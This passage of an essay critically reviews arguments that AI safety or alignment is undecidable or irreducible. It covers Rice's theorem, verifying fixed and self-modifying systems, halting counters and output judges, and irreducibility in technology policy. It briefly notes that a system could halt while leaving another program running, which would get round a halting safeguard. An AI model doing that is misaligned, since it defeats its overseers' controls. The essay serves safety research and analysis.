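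Fox makes similar points about other traits people might want in a machine. A self-driving bus with less than a second to avoid an accident can't behave morally if it deliberates too long. A program that writes a secret into its memory and then erases it may leak the secret to anyone watching the memory, even if the secret never appears in the output.

Fox proves that if a trait requires programs to run within a computable time limit, then whether a program has the trait doesn't depend only on the function it computes, because a slowed-down version can compute the same function but exceed the limit. The only exception is the trivial trait that no program has. Fox conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence all have such limits. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't show that they are undecidable, because it applies only to traits that depend solely on the function computed.

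These traits may still be undecidable for another reason, and a time limit alone is unlikely to make intelligence decidable. Suppose A is an intelligent program and *p* is any program with a given input. We can write a program B that receives a question *n* characters long and first runs *p* for *n* steps. If *p* has stopped by then, B outputs nonsense. Otherwise, it answers as A would.

If *p* never stops, B gives the same answers as A after a short delay. If *p* stops, B answers every question above a certain length with nonsense. As long as the definition of intelligence allows the delay but excludes the nonsense, a method for recognising intelligence would solve the halting problem.

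Fox is therefore right that Rice's theorem may not apply, but the conclusion of Alfonseca and colleagues probably holds on other grounds. However, the argument about B requires questions of unlimited length, because if both question length and running time are limited, one can in principle test every question.

### Programs that developers choose

The theorems cover arbitrary programs, but developers choose which programs to build. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that, fortunately, our task is not to control a highly intelligent machine that might as well have come from outer space. Developers who want a predictable program can write one that is easy to analyse, just as they can use a language in which every program halts.

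Fox replies that this advantage is shrinking. Developers of neural networks choose the design and the training data, but they don't program the resulting behaviour directly and often can't explain it. If more powerful models are also harder to interpret, future systems might be almost as opaque as a machine from outer space.

However, an opaque program is still a specific program, and its developers have its complete code and can run it on any input they choose. Understanding it may take more work than anyone can manage, but no theorem shows that it is beyond analysis.

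A system that writes and runs new code comes closer to the case of arbitrary programs, which undecidability results cover. If it will run any program a user supplies, it is a universal machine, and no method can determine for every request whether the resulting program will finish. This result does not establish how many of the requests people actually make are hard to predict.

### Verifying a fixed system

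In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can fully verify the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), treated as a universal system that can modify itself. For a system that doesn't change, the paper concludes that no checker can always be right, always reach a verdict and always be fast.

For systems with unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. For a system with fixed memory, the obstacle is again the number of possible states. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. One could in principle work out the best move in each, but just visiting every position once, at a billion per second, would take about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> years.

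If P and PSPACE differ, as most researchers expect, no method can quickly check every finite system against every safety requirement. This too is a worst-case result, so some systems may still be easy to check, just as chess players can solve many positions, such as those with a forced checkmate in two moves.

A checker can be both fast and reliable if it is allowed to answer "unknown". For example, it could search for a proof of safety for an hour and answer "unknown" if it didn't find one. How useful it is depends on how often it finds a proof. The theorems don't prevent it from finding one for most systems that people design to be verifiable, but for a very complex system it might answer "unknown" nearly every time.

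Alfonseca and colleagues expect verification to be of little use for superintelligence. They say it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need broad information about the world. This is a reasonable engineering concern, but it doesn't follow from undecidability.

### Verifying a system that changes

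The dynamic part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. It proves that, for certain rules, no method can determine for every program whether its safety status will stay the same, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. The proof has three requirements:

- The function that the new version computes depends only on the function that the old version computed.
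- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe.

Keeping the same safety status is then a non-trivial property of the function a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no method can determine whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule produces a new version that never finishes on any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and we can predict this without examining the program. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

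The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Let the current version be the program S from the discussion of Rice's theorem, which outputs 1 if *p* has stopped within *n* steps and 0 otherwise. Suppose both outputs are harmless, but the rule replaces every 1 with something harmful. The current version is certainly safe, but the next version is safe only if *p* never stops.

The paper also claims, too strongly, that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose function has stopped changing. Suppose a program's last step replaces any number above 100 with 100, and the rule can rewrite everything except this step. The program may keep changing forever, but we know that no version will ever output a number above 100.

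Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule can avoid the theorem but removes some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also says that no universal theorem can answer in advance whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe, because that is an empirical question. As with the checks that Moser and colleagues studied, the existence of hard cases doesn't show how often a real system will produce one.

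### Finite machines and limited periods

Real computers have finite memory, and most forecasts cover a limited period. For a deterministic system, "Will this system cause harm within a year?" is decidable if we have a precise definition of harm, a complete model of the system and its surroundings, and all of its inputs, because we could answer it by running the model for a simulated year.

When a system's future inputs are unknown, there may be too many possible inputs to test. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could test them all.

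The time hierarchy theorem also limits how fast any method can predict all the answers of an AI system that efficiently runs whatever program it receives. But a forecaster may need to predict only one fact about one kind of request, and the limit may not apply to that narrower task.

Gumbau Mezquita answers the objection about finite memory by arguing that a safety guarantee must hold for whatever hardware a self-modifying system might use next. No method can settle such questions for every system across all memory sizes, but stating a maximum size makes them decidable.

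With these limits in place, the argument shows that checking every case can take too much computation, but it no longer shows that a forecast is impossible in principle. Whether another method would need less computation depends on the system.

### Building systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if nobody can verify every program, developers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They develop this approach further in the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

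Even with a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input, no method can determine, for every AI model, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. But developers could build infinitely many acceptable models by starting with components that they have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that they have proved to preserve this property.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because it performs a fixed amount of computation. A language model that produces one token at a time might never end its answer, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, even though each call finishes. A counter that stops the whole agent after a set number of steps prevents this.

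They claim that guaranteed halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, meaning that it always satisfies the judge. Their method for a network with *L*-bit inputs is to run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and give each output to the judge. This works only because input length is limited. Without that limit, even questions about programs that always halt can be undecidable, as S shows.

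Trying every input is rarely practical, so Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear function, and working through the regions instead. They give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable limit, as opposed to the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states of a million bits of memory. But even 2<sup>80</sup> steps would take millions of years, as the earlier table of memory sizes shows.

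Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe. In Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, the program halts in exactly the cases where it causes harm. A system can also halt after starting another program that keeps running.

The journal version also describes making a system halt by reducing its reward the longer it runs, until nothing it could achieve would be worth continuing for. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the reward its developers specified, and whether a trained model does so is the paper's original question.

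### Can trained networks have built-in guarantees?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input. Developers can guarantee a property that holds for every possible set of weights. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a network outputs the probability that an image shows a cat, and a final operation can keep that output between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are.

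This operation doesn't ensure that pictures of cats receive high probabilities. That depends on the weights. Nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat to check them against, and harmlessness is even harder to define.

A similar construction runs the judge on every output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. For any network that halts, the judge therefore accepts the final output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge remains the main difficulty. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm caused by a series of individually acceptable outputs.

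Another difficulty is that a property of the components may not carry over to the whole. If each of two components can raise a number by at most 1, the two together can raise it by 2. Melo and colleagues don't identify a set of components and ways of combining them that would preserve harmlessness, and in both versions of the paper they leave the application to language models for future work.

Trained networks can be designed to guarantee some properties, such as limits on running time or on the form of the output. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee by design that a general-purpose model's answers will be harmless.

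### From undecidable to irreducible

Some researchers go beyond undecidability and claim that advanced AI is computationally irreducible. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the halting problem and Gödel's theorem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable. They conclude that perfect alignment is unattainable.

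Universality alone does not imply that a system is unpredictable or that it cannot be aligned. If a universal machine wastes most of its steps, its results can be predicted in far fewer steps. Many questions about a universal machine may also be easy to answer. A system can be aligned even if no general method can verify the alignment of every such system. For example, a program that displays only whole numbers always satisfies a judge that accepts whole numbers.

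The paper's experiments don't test irreducibility. Chatbots debated ten ethical topics while a person or other chatbots made provocative arguments, producing 1,029 comments. Opinions shifted more often among the open models than among the proprietary ones. We can't tell from this difference whether there is a shortcut for computing the models' individual replies, but a pattern like this could help someone forecast how a group of chatbots will behave.

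### Irreducibility in policy

*Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) applies irreducibility to the regulation of quantum technologies. It argues that if a technology's development has no reliable predictive shortcut, policies based only on prediction are fragile. It recommends that regulators instead compare many possible rules, try some of them under controlled conditions, and revise them as results come in.

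One example is Europe's supply of parts for quantum technologies. A government could compare production subsidies, coordinated public purchasing, agreements with several suppliers, and common standards, instead of relying on a forecast of which part will become scarce. It would publish thresholds in advance, such as a maximum dependence on one supplier, and reconsider its policies whenever a threshold was crossed.

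Uricchio and Scagliola treat irreducibility as a "methodological hypothesis". They warn that nobody has shown regulatory systems to be irreducible or social behaviour to be fully computable. They also cite Israeli and Goldenfeld to argue that some aggregate quantities may be predictable even if the details are not. They recommend using predictions where a suitable summary exists.

Their advice doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Missing information about costs, politics and competitors is enough to make relying on one forecast risky. As they point out, established methods such as robust decision-making test policies against many possible futures. These methods don't need to assume irreducibility.

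The hypothesis could even weaken the case for policy experiments. A pilot scheme is useful only if its results carry over to a larger scale or a later time, which requires some regularity that a forecaster could also use. Without such regularity, a government could learn little from a successful pilot about what would happen if it extended the scheme to the whole country.

A proof of irreducibility would matter most to a regulator who had an accurate model of the process and wanted answers faster than the model could run. Regulators have no such model of how a technology, its market and its users will develop together, so their forecasts are likely to fail for lack of information before computing speed becomes the main obstacle.
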